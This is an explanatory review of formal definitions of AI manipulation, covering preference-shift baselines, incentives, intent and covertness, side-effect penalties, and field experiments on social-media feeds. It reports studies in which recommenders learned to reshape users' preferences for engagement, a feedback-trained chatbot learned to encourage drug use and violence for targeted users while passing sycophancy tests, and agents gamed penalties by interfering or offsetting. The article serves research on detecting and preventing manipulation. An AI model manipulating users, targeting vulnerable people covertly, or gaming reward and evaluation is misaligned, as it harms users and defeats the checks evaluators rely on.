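# Formal definitions of AI manipulation: natural preference shifts, causal incentives and intent

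## What is a formal definition of manipulation meant to settle?

AI systems change the people they interact with. A news feed alters what its readers care about and a chatbot alters what its users believe, and often that is harmless or even the purpose of the product. Here, *influence* means any such change in a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, whether good or bad. *Manipulation* is undue influence, but people disagree about what makes influence undue. A formal definition of manipulation is an attempt to answer that question mathematically, precisely enough that someone with a description of the system and the person could calculate whether the definition applies.

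Machine-learning researchers proposed most of the existing definitions between 2020 and 2024. They focused mainly on recommender systems (the software that picks the next video, post or article for a user) and tested their ideas mostly on simulated people. Some definitions measure how far a system moves a person's preferences from where they would have gone without it. Others depend on whether the system gains by changing the person, or on whether it intends the change.

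### Why a machine needs a definition of its own

A human manipulator usually wants something from the victim, but software can come to change people even though no designer wanted it to. For example, a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) treats the second route, in cases such as news recommendation, as a form of cheating that the designers never ruled out, because they specified the goal (accuracy) but not how to reach it. In the paper's simulations, ordinary training mostly left this route unused. Adding an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best made the users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, although the measure of success stayed the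 same. The simulated users were built so that their interests could drift, so the experiment is not evidence about real audiences. It does show that you cannot tell from a system's objective alone whether the system will change people to meet it.

Training on approval can produce manipulation in a similar way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small chatbot that its developer had already trained for safety and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In a therapy-like setting, some of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging drug use, violence or theft, and within a few rounds it learned to do so. When only 2% of the users rewarded this, it learned to identify them from cues in their background and gave the others appropriate advice. It often scored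 no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. The simulated users were language models, so the result gives little indication of how often real people would trigger such behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists training on human feedback among the methods that may reward manipulation.

A developer who wants to prevent this needs a way to measure it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that the usual engagement metrics ignore changes in users' preferences, good or bad. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well as long as the user stayed engaged. With a computable measure of unwanted change, a developer could compare recommenders before release or subtract a penalty for that change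 from the training score.

Auditors also need a formal definition of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that researchers at Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave a language model a covert goal, such as winning participants over to one side of a policy question. They recorded how often the model used manipulative cues and how far participants changed their beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. They called the measure of change *persuasive* efficacy, because honest and manipulative cues could both have produced it. The frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how many participants changed their minds. The experiments measure influence well, but a formal definition should supply the further criterion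 needed to identify which of those participants the model manipulated.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Philosophers have worked on the human version of the problem since at least the late 1970s, and they usually place manipulation between two other kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons that they can weigh for themselves. Coercion removes options: the robber who demands money or your life leaves your reasoning intact and relies on you to choose the only acceptable alternative. (Usage varies. For Akbulut and colleagues "persuasion" covers any influence aimed at belief or behaviour, and manipulation is the harmful part of it.)

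Deception means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Most researchers on AI manipulation treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since one can also manipulate people with the truth. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

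In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle groups most accounts of what the cases of manipulation have in common under three headings.

- *Bypassing reason.* The influence gets round the person's deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising to do. Read strictly, this misses guilt trips and nagging, which the victim can hardly fail to notice. Read loosely, as any non-rational influence, it takes in graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview.
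- *Trickery.* The manipulator induces some faulty state of mind, which may be a false belief but also a misplaced fear or an excess of guilt. Iago's treatment of Othello fits perfectly. Peer pressure and emotional blackmail fit badly, because they need not involve any mistake about the facts.
- *Pressure.* The manipulator makes refusal costly, though less costly than a coercer would. This suits nagging and blackmail and leaves out Iago, and most of its proponents claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

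Each account handles cases that another gets wrong. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers the cases but doesn't explain what they have in common. Others doubt that manipulation has necessary and sufficient conditions. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that it is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill makes a more practical suggestion, that applied ethics should isolate the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Formal definitions are probably best read this way. Each makes a particular feature calculable, so it will miss clear cases of manipulation that lack that feature.

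### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

The most useful list of such features for AI systems comes from Carroll, Chan and their co-authors Henry Ashton and David Krueger. They looked for a notion of manipulation that does not depend on what a system's designers wanted, and arranged the possibilities along four axes.

A system has an *incentive* to change someone if doing so would raise its reward, or lower its loss, during training. Incentives explain where much manipulative behaviour comes from, but they are a poor test of whether it has occurred, because a system may never learn to act on them. Manipulative behaviour can also arise without an incentive. A language model can pick it up by imitating internet text, and a system with random settings could in principle behave manipulatively to any degree by accident.

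*Intent* separates accidental behaviour from systematic behaviour. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They use the word without making any claim about consciousness or moral status, and they do not excuse designers from responsibility. Suppose that a recommender in training tries random items, and one of them covertly harms a user in a way that happens to increase the system's reward. The incentive, the covertness and the harm are all present, but the system found the behaviour by chance and may not repeat it. A definition without intent would count this as manipulation. Adding intent excludes such cases, but it requires a way to detect planning in a system whose model of the world, if it has one, is hidden in its parameters.

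Measuring harm would miss some manipulation because, as Noggle notes, manipulation can benefit its target and still be wrong. This is why showing that a nudge (a small change in how a choice is presented, meant to improve the decision) helps people does not end the debate over nudges. Measuring harm also requires a view about which changes are bad. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by counting all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object with the example of a tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises so that students learn faster. The program has an incentive to change what its students believe, but it has to do so to be useful.

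*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It matters because someone who does not notice an influence cannot consent to it or resist it.

The formal work has addressed three of these axes. Definitions that compare a person's preferences with a baseline use the difference as a stand-in for harm. The further the preferences depart from where a course of events the designer trusts would have led, the more suspect the change. Causal definitions concern incentives, specifically whether a system can affect its score by influencing the person. Definitions of intent concern whether the system acted as it did in order to bring about the change.

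Researchers have mostly described covertness in words rather than mathematically. One obstacle is deciding which kind of ignorance counts. A person may not know how a recommender chooses items, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every context. Covertness is also hard to measure. People can be wrong about what a system is doing to them, and they are likely to say yes if asked "did it try to change your mind?" Even the designers may not understand the strategy that a system has learned.

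It is also unclear whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. But a parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging seems to fit neither category. The parent knows what is going on and does not welcome it, but refusing was a perfectly acceptable option. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which applies incentives, intent and covertness to a draft of the European Union's AI law, treats covertness as a good proxy that sometimes fails.

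Recent studies of chatbots still describe manipulation in words rather than defining it formally. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) starts from covert influence and the contrast between stated and hidden intent, then adds that an act can be manipulation without having every feature on its list. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, but it measures the shift in the user's beliefs. The experiment builds in the covertness by giving the model a hidden objective from the start.

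### A recommender with two steps

A toy example with invented numbers helps show where the formal definitions differ. A user arrives with broad interests, and the recommender shows her one of two items. If shown item G, she clicks with probability 0.6 and her interests stay broad. If shown item N, she clicks with probability 0.5, but seeing it leaves her absorbed in a single topic, whether or not she clicks. She then gets a second recommendation, which she clicks with probability 0.6 if her interests are still broad and 0.9 if she is absorbed, since a person with one overriding interest is easier to please.

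| First item | Chance of first click | User afterwards | Chance of second click | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.6 | broad | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| N | 0.5 | absorbed | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The closest precedent is a simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023). The recommender learned by trial and error which political content to show. It consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed more often.

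A *policy* is a system's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The toy recommender has two simple policies, "show G first" and "show N first". The *reward* is the number the system is trained to increase, here one point per click. The user's interests affect the reward only through the clicks they lead to.

To say that N changed the user, one has to separate cause from coincidence. If a platform's records show that most people who saw N are absorbed in one topic, N may have absorbed them, or the recommender may have been showing N to people who were already absorbed. An *intervention* sets one thing by hand and leaves the rest to run as usual. For example, if a coin toss decides who sees N, any systematic difference between the two groups is due to N. A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, such as what a user who saw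 N and became absorbed would care about now if the recommender had shown her G. Nobody can observe both histories of the same person, so the answer always rests partly on a model.

Measuring a system's effect requires choosing a *baseline*, the course of events with which that effect is compared. For a recommender, the baseline could be a feed in date order, a competitor's product or no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues (2022) used a recommender that picks items at random, as an approximation to having no recommender. Experiments on people involve the same choice. The control group of Akbulut and colleagues read information cards that themselves favoured one option, so the study measured how much more the chatbot influenced people than the slanted cards did. The draft law that Franklin and colleagues examined, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, referred to causing people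 to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", but did not specify a baseline.

The last ingredient is the *optimisation horizon*, which is how far ahead training counts reward. A *myopic* system counts only the next click, so it shows G, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, and the user keeps her broad interests. Longer horizons usually come with a discount factor, a weight on later rewards. With weight *w* on the second click, G is worth 0.6 + 0.6*w* and N is worth 0.5 + 0.9*w*, so N is worth more when *w* exceeds one third. At full weight, G totals 1.2 and N totals 1.4, so the system shows N and changes the user's interests.

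## How can a change in preferences be compared with the change that would have happened anyway?

No platform has a record of the preferences that the user in the toy example would have developed without the recommender. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating such preferences from the records platforms do keep of what they showed each person and what the person picked. Their method uses a model to predict how preferences would change under a given recommender, and a measure to compare that prediction with a change the designer trusts.

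### Inferring preferences from clicks

The method describes each item by a list of numbers, *x*, with one number per feature, such as how much the item is about music or politics. Another list of the same length, *u*, gives the user's preferences, meaning how much she currently values each feature. Her engagement with an item is the product *x*·*u*, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A purely political item is (0, 1), so the engagement of a user with preferences (0.2, 0.9) is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. "Preferences" here means only whatever explains what someone clicks at the moment, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out longer-term preferences.

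The user's preferences are part of a larger hidden state, which contains everything about her that affects her later behaviour, including her beliefs about what the feed will show next. At each step the recommender presents a *slate* (a list of items), the user picks an item, and her hidden state changes. Earlier simulations of recommenders used hand-written rules for these changes. Carroll's group wanted to learn the effects of these changes from data, without having to describe the hidden state.

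They still had to assume a *choice model*, a rule that connects preferences to clicks. They used the conditional logit model, a standard formula in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to the item's share of the slate times e^(β*x*·*u*). Here β measures how consistently the user follows her preferences. Suppose half the slate suits her perfectly (*x*·*u* = 1) and the other half leaves her indifferent (*x*·*u* = 0). She picks a suitable item 73% of the time if β = 1 and 98% of the time if β = 4.

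A lot depends on this assumption because β and the size of *u* enter the formula only as a product. A user with strong preferences who chooses erratically and a user with weak preferences who chooses consistently can therefore produce identical clicks. The paper's experiments avoid this ambiguity by giving every preference vector the same length. Carroll and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that inferring preferences while also learning how they change seems too hard without it, and that earlier work assumed far more, namely the full rules of preference change. When they tested the method with a somewhat inaccurate choice model, its estimates held up fairly well. Larger errors in the choice model worsened the method's predictions of clicks, which would give a developer some warning, but only about errors that show up in clicks.

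Given a choice model, one can train a neural network on past slates and choices. The network takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over her preferences at the next step. The choice model turns this distribution into a prediction of her next click, and training adjusts the network to reduce prediction errors. The network thus learns to infer preferences that would explain the clicks, without any data on users' actual preferences.

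Simulation can test a recommender before the platform releases it. The network estimates a user's present preferences from her real history, the new recommender picks a slate, and the model draws a click. That slate and click are added to her history as though they had happened, and the cycle repeats. Averaging over many simulated futures gives a forecast of where her preferences would go. The forecast's accuracy depends on how well the network works on histories that the old recommender never produced, so it helps if the records come from many different recommenders.

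A forecast that starts today also misses any changes the old recommender has already made to the user's preferences. To account for these, the paper adds a procedure in which one network estimates the user's initial preferences from her later clicks, and another predicts how they would have changed under a different recommender. In tests, this was somewhat less accurate than the forecast. It also recovers only the user's initial preferences, not the rest of her hidden state.

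### Which changes to trust

A designer can't tell from a forecast of someone's preferences whether to worry. Carroll and colleagues have the designer name some *safe shifts*, changes he or she is willing to trust, and treat departures from them as suspect, instead of trying to define a bad change. No such list will be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless recommenders, which they accept for the sake of caution.

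The simplest definition of a safe shift is no shift, which makes the user's initial preferences the baseline. The paper calls this "very crude", since people's preferences also change on their own. In their 2023 survey of manipulation, Carroll and colleagues add that many changes a system causes are welcome, as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed.

The other candidate is the *natural preference shift*, the change that would have occurred without the system. Ideally, this would be the change in an omniscient user with full agency over how her preferences develop. She could access and process all the content directly, instead of depending on a small and biased slate. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the paper uses the random recommender instead. Any drift that remains under this recommender can't be the result of a strategy, because it has none.

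A user with a random feed is far from omniscient. She sees only a small part of what exists, and her feed reflects the make-up of the catalogue. If nine in ten videos are about football, so are nine in ten recommendations. She may also find the feed so dull that she stops using it. The paper's simulation ruled out both the skew and the quitting, because its catalogue covered all topics evenly and its users had to pick something from every slate. On a real platform, a random recommender would also influence the user, though not by design.

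### Measuring the gap

To compare an induced shift with a safe one, the paper looks at the items the user picks under the recommender. For each item it takes the value the item has for her now and subtracts the value it would have had if her preferences had followed the safe course. Writing *u* for her induced preferences and *s* for the safe ones, the measure is

*D* = the expected sum, over all steps, of (*x*·*u* − *x*·*s*).

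Suppose a user's initial preferences for music and politics are (1, 0). The recommender changes them to (0.2, 0.9), whereas a random recommender would have left her with (0.8, 0.3), her natural preferences. She now picks the political item (0, 1), which is worth 0.9 under her current preferences, 0.3 under her natural ones and 0 under her initial ones. The gap is 0.6 against the natural baseline and 0.9 against the initial one. *D* is best understood as the part of a recommender's success that depends on having changed the user.

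*D* lacks two properties of a mathematical distance, although Carroll and colleagues call it one. First, a distance is zero only between identical things. Suppose the recommender had destroyed the user's interest in music and left her interest in politics at its natural level, giving (0, 0.3). The political item is worth 0.3 to her either way, so *D* is zero, and it stays zero as long as the recommender never shows her any music. Second, a distance is never negative. If the recommender had reduced her interests in both topics to (0.2, 0.1), the political item would be worth 0.1 instead of 0.3, and *D* would be −0.2. Subtracting *D* as a penalty would then add 0.2 to the recommender's score. Because *D* is a sum, a negative gap at one step can also offset a positive gap at another.

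The paper notes that one could easily use another measure, and more recent work does. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limiting influence using a true distance between the user's expected preferences under a policy and under a baseline policy, with one cap on the distance at each step and another on the total over time. With ordinary straight-line distance, the user who lost her interest in music would be 0.8 away from her natural preferences, and the loss would count whatever the recommender showed her. But comparing *expected* preferences can miss other changes. Suppose a recommender has an even chance of leaving a user at (1, 0) or at (0, 1), while the baseline policy would leave her at (0.5, 0.5). The distance is zero because the averages are the same, even though the recommender always drives her to one extreme or the other.

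*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) closes this gap by comparing whole probability distributions. It counts a system as influencing someone whenever the system changes the probabilities of the ways her preferences might develop. This covers both the lost interest and the even chance of extremes. However, the definition is binary, and almost any real system would meet it.

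### From a measure to a training objective

The 2022 paper uses *D* to train recommenders as well as to compare them. It starts from engagement, *x*·*u*, and subtracts *D* against the initial preferences, *u*₀, with weight *a*, and *D* against the natural preferences, *n*, with weight *b*. Collecting the terms for a single step gives

(1 − *a* − *b*) *x*·*u* + *a* *x*·*u*₀ + *b* *x*·*n*.

As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, dividing through by 1 − *a* − *b* turns this into engagement plus a positive multiple of each of the other two terms. In the experiments all three terms had equal weight, which corresponds to setting *a* and *b* to one third each. (With *a* and *b* adding up to more than 1, the first term would turn negative, and the recommender would gain by giving users things they currently dislike.)

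So in practice the penalty becomes a reward for items that would please the user as she is now, as she was when she first arrived, and as she would have been after a random feed. For the user in the example, the political item scores 0.9 + 0 + 0.3 = 1.2, while a music item (1, 0) scores 0.2 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.0. The penalised recommender would therefore show her music, whereas one trained on engagement alone would show her politics. Changing her preferences would also raise its reward less, because a change in her present preferences directly affects only one of the three terms. Carroll and colleagues describe the combination as hedging between several imperfect definitions of value.

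*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) identifies two weaknesses in using natural preferences as the standard. A system trained this way has no incentive to help people develop better preferences than they would have developed anyway, and it may still gain from influencing them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Left alone, he never tries and keeps the ambition. A system that serves those natural preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. The paper treats this as a flaw in judging by natural preferences alone, whereas the 2022 objective at least includes a term for what the person wants now.

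### What the simulation found

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's preferences to check an estimate of them, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. Preferences and items were points on a circle, and a user valued an item more the closer it was to her preferences. The users' preferences changed according to a model adapted from economics, in which people adopt preferences they expect to be easier to satisfy. The users expected future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one.

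The researchers built two attractors into the circle. Users near 80° or 270° chose more consistently than users elsewhere, and the effect was much stronger at 270° (β = 4) than at 80° (β = 1). Consistent users are easier to please, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving people towards 270°. The users started around 130°, and with a random recommender they drifted towards 80° but stayed fairly spread out.

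The researchers trained recommenders with *reinforcement learning* (RL), a method in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring reward. They trained some to maximize reward over a long horizon and others to be myopic, maximizing only immediate reward. In the first set of tests, they trained and scored the recommenders with full access to the simulated users' true preferences. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

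| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon RL, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon RL, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised RL recommender got the most engagement by driving users into a narrow region of the circle far from where they began. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their natural preferences. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less. With the penalty, the RL recommender kept users much closer to both baselines.

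Subtracting values in the table gives *D*. Measured against natural preferences, *D* falls from 8.58 without the penalty to 0.71 with it. Measured against initial preferences, *D* for the penalised RL recommender is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. Negative "distances" therefore occur in practice, and this one means that, on average, these users were picking items that suited their initial preferences better than their current ones.

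The researchers trained the penalised recommenders to increase this same sum, with the same equal weights, so part of its large rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is by construction. The rise shows that training can find a policy that does well on the objective, but it isn't independent evidence that the objective tracks anything users would care about. The comparison between the two unpenalised recommenders is better evidence, because neither was trained on the sum and the more aggressive one still scored lower. The plots of users' preferences also support the method, although judging by eye which plot looks worse doesn't establish what the users would have endorsed. The RL recommender loses about 30% of its engagement, which the paper calls slight but few commercial platforms would.

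Real developers would not know users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the test using only what a platform could record, a dataset of 10,000 histories of 10 steps each. They trained the user model on three quarters of the histories and tested its predictions on the rest. The predictions were nearly as good as those of a benchmark built with knowledge of how the simulated users worked. The researchers then used the learned model to train recommenders, to score them, or both. The next table compares the true sum for each long-horizon recommender with the learned model's estimate.

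| Training | Penalty | True sum | Estimated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the simulated users | no | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| On the simulated users | yes | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| On the learned model | no | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| On the learned model | yes | 15.52 | 15.15 |

A recommender trained entirely on the learned model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users, and the penalised recommenders always scored better in the estimates. This is the paper's most encouraging result, because it suggests a developer could catch a bad policy before releasing it.

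The learned model overestimated the scores of both unpenalised recommenders, giving one more than twice its true score. In each case it estimated that users' natural counterparts would have liked the chosen items, when they would actually have disliked them. A likely reason is that these recommenders led users into situations that were rare in the training data, which is also where a developer would most need accurate estimates. The paper reports that the estimates preserve the ranking of the recommenders, but they put the two penalised ones in the wrong order. The difference is small, but two serious candidates for release might well be that close.

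The recorded histories also made the natural baseline easier to estimate. In half of them, the recommender had shown the random baseline's slate 80% of the time. Carroll and colleagues chose this to represent a platform that had already tried something close to the safe policy. If a company had never run anything like a random feed, the model would have to extrapolate much further. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed the users so that an RL system would act on its incentive to change them, which need not happen in other settings.

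Later researchers have adopted the definition more readily than the estimator. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites the 2022 paper as an example of learning how preferences change from data, but bases its own analysis on an existing model in which people interpret new content in line with what they already believe. The one other data-based attempt it mentions, by Wang and co-authors in 2023, mainly concerns changes that come from outside the recommender. The 2024 paper on changing reward functions assumes that the rules of preference change are known and leaves real human data to future work. Kanwal and Tran offer a framework without experiments. Testing the natural baseline properly would require field experiments that change or remove people's feeds.

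### Penalties that reward the wrong thing

The choice of baseline had already been a problem in research on *side effects*, the damage a system does to its surroundings while carrying out an unrelated task. A robot carrying a box across a room should not break the vases on the way, but nobody can list everything it should leave alone. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied penalties that subtract from the task reward, at each step, a multiple of the difference between the current state of the world and a baseline state. They tested several baselines on small grid-like boards, where a simple learning agent could move around and handle objects.

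The most obvious baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the system began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, who will eat it if the agent does nothing. Eating the sushi is irreversible, but the agent doesn't cause it. Without any penalty, the agent mostly left the sushi alone. When the researchers penalised it for departures from the starting state, it learned to take the sushi off the belt under two of the three measures of difference they tried. They call this *interference*.

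For people, the counterpart is a baseline of initial preferences. A recommender penalized for shifts away from that baseline gains if it stops a teenager's tastes from maturing. The 2024 paper describes a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy a client by the standards he had at the start. If he approved of unhealthy ways of thinking then, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was about to question them on his own. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that they don't want a system that tries to keep people the same, which is one reason they never use initial preferences alone.

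Krakovna's group also tried an *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer gains by removing it. But this baseline caused a different problem. On another board, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step for as long as the vase stays whole. With most of the measures, the agent learned to lift the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Krakovna and colleagues call this undoing of its own good effect *offsetting*.

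Suppose an app earns 10 points when a smoker quits and loses 1 point for every day her habits differ from what they would have been without it. Without the app, she would have kept smoking. If she stays off cigarettes for 30 days, the app scores 10 − 30 = −20. If she relapses after one day, it scores 10 − 1 = 9. The app would do best by helping her quit and then getting her smoking again.

The natural-shift baseline is a version of the inaction baseline that uses a random recommender in place of inaction, so it has the same weakness. Suppose the two numbers now represent a user's interest in general news and in conspiracy theories. She starts at (0.5, 0.5) and would have drifted to (0, 1) with a random feed, but a good recommender has brought her to (0.8, 0.2). Under the equally weighted objective, a news item scores 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3 and a conspiracy item scores 0.2 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.7. To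 maximize this objective, the recommender should now show her the conspiracy item, which may reverse the improvement. The 2022 simulation could not have revealed this problem because it had no category for beneficial changes.

To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues used a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Turner and co-authors had proposed. It compares the present state with the one that would exist if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. The agent is penalized only once, when it lifts the vase, and has no reason to put it back. Comparing only the present states misses delayed effects. If the agent places a vase on the belt, nothing has broken by the next step, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore ran both situations forward with the agent idle and compared the two futures. With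 that correction, the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting on their boards.

Applied to a recommender, this baseline would reset each day to the user's current preferences, including any changes the recommender had already caused. The recommender would have no incentive to reverse a good change, but also none to repair a bad one. If it had driven a user to an extreme last month, today's baseline would start from that extreme, and leading her back would count as a new deviation. An inaction baseline that starts from the user's first day on the platform still counts the earlier damage as a deviation, but it also keeps penalizing every improvement.

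The measure of difference matters as well as the baseline. Some of the measures that Krakovna's group tested penalise only what the agent can no longer undo. With these, the agent avoided offsetting even under the ordinary inaction baseline, because it can always put the vase back and so is not penalised for lifting it. Their preferred measure, *relative reachability*, calculates how much harder each possible state is to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averages the results. Unlike a cruder measure in their tests, it distinguishes between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred. An equivalent for people might penalise a system for closing off interests instead of for changing them. Kanwal and Tran suggest something similar, without formalising it, when they argue that the less certain a system is about what a person wants, the more it should protect her ability to shape her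 own future.

Every inaction baseline requires a fairly harmless way for the system to do nothing. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road crashes if the driver does nothing, so a system that steers it would not be penalized for spilling the passenger's coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Recommenders have to show something, which is why the 2022 paper needed a random feed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* concedes that an *inaction policy*, under which the system always does nothing, is hard to define in practice, and recommends extra caution about influence where this is hardest. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on the context and suggest that for educational software it might be a human tutor. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is not good enough for someone whose present course includes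 addiction or violence.

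## Can the change without the system be measured on real people?

Carroll and colleagues could calculate their simulated users' natural preferences because they had written the rules by which those preferences changed. For real people, the closest substitute is a field experiment that randomly assigns some users to keep a platform's ranking algorithm and others to get an alternative, which is usually another system. Such an experiment can estimate how differently the two feeds affect a group of people on average, but it can't show how any one person would have developed without the system.

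Let Y(1) be a user's answer to a survey question after a few months with the algorithm, and Y(0) the answer she would have given after the same months with the other feed. The algorithm's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both answers, but if users are assigned to the feeds at random, the difference between the two groups' average answers is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018), a paper on the randomised tests companies run on their users, gives two conditions for this. There must be only one version of each feed, and one user's feed must not affect another user's answer. Social media platforms tend to violate both conditions.

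### What researchers have compared

When Twitter introduced a ranked home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used this control group of nearly 2 million daily active accounts to measure *algorithmic amplification*, the extra reach that tweets gain from ranking. If 2% of users with the ranked timeline see a party's tweets on a given day, compared with 1% of users with the chronological one, the amplification is 100%. In six of the seven countries studied, the main right-wing party gained more from ranking than the main left-wing party did.

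Amplification describes what people saw, so it can't show whether their preferences changed. It also depends on whether one measures it for individual politicians or for a whole party. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach the same 10 people chronologically and 20 people with ranking. Each has an amplification of 100%. If their ranked audiences are identical, the party's amplification is also 100%. If those audiences don't overlap, the party reaches 40 people instead of 10, and its amplification is 300%. Huszár and colleagues suggest that overlapping audiences explain why they found differences between parties but no link between individual politicians' amplification and their party.

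Other experiments asked people about their attitudes. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users engaged less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, point out that switching an algorithm off may be a poor test of what it did while it was on. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers recorded which feed each of 4,965 active American users had been using, then paid them to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned one. The experiment could therefore measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

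Researchers have also compared a platform's algorithm with modified versions of it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited X users during the 2024 US election campaign and had them install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved such posts down for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept X's own ranking. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X to test five alternative rankings. One favoured posts likely to appeal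 to both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news from credible outlets. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a 2020 experiment on Facebook that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

The main outcome in several of these studies was *affective polarization*, hostility towards the opposing party. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards a party's supporters, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. They report other effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary.

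| Experiment | Comparison | People and duration | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Ranked or chronological Twitter timeline | Nearly 2 million daily active controls; data from April to August 2020 | UK amplification: Labour 112%, Conservatives 176% |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Switching X's algorithm on | About 1,200 users; 7 weeks | Political attitudes 0.12 SD more conservative |
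| Gauthier and colleagues | Switching X's algorithm off | About 3,800 users; 7 weeks | 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from zero |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts or X's own ranking | 727 users; 7 days of changed feeds | 2.1 degrees warmer to the opposing party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts or X's own ranking | 529 users; 7 days of changed feeds | 2.5 degrees colder |
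| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings or the platforms' own | 9,386 users; up to 6 months | Affective polarization 0.03 SD lower |
| *Like-minded sources on Facebook* | A third less like-minded content or the usual feed | 23,377 users; 2020 election | No measurable change on eight attitude measures |

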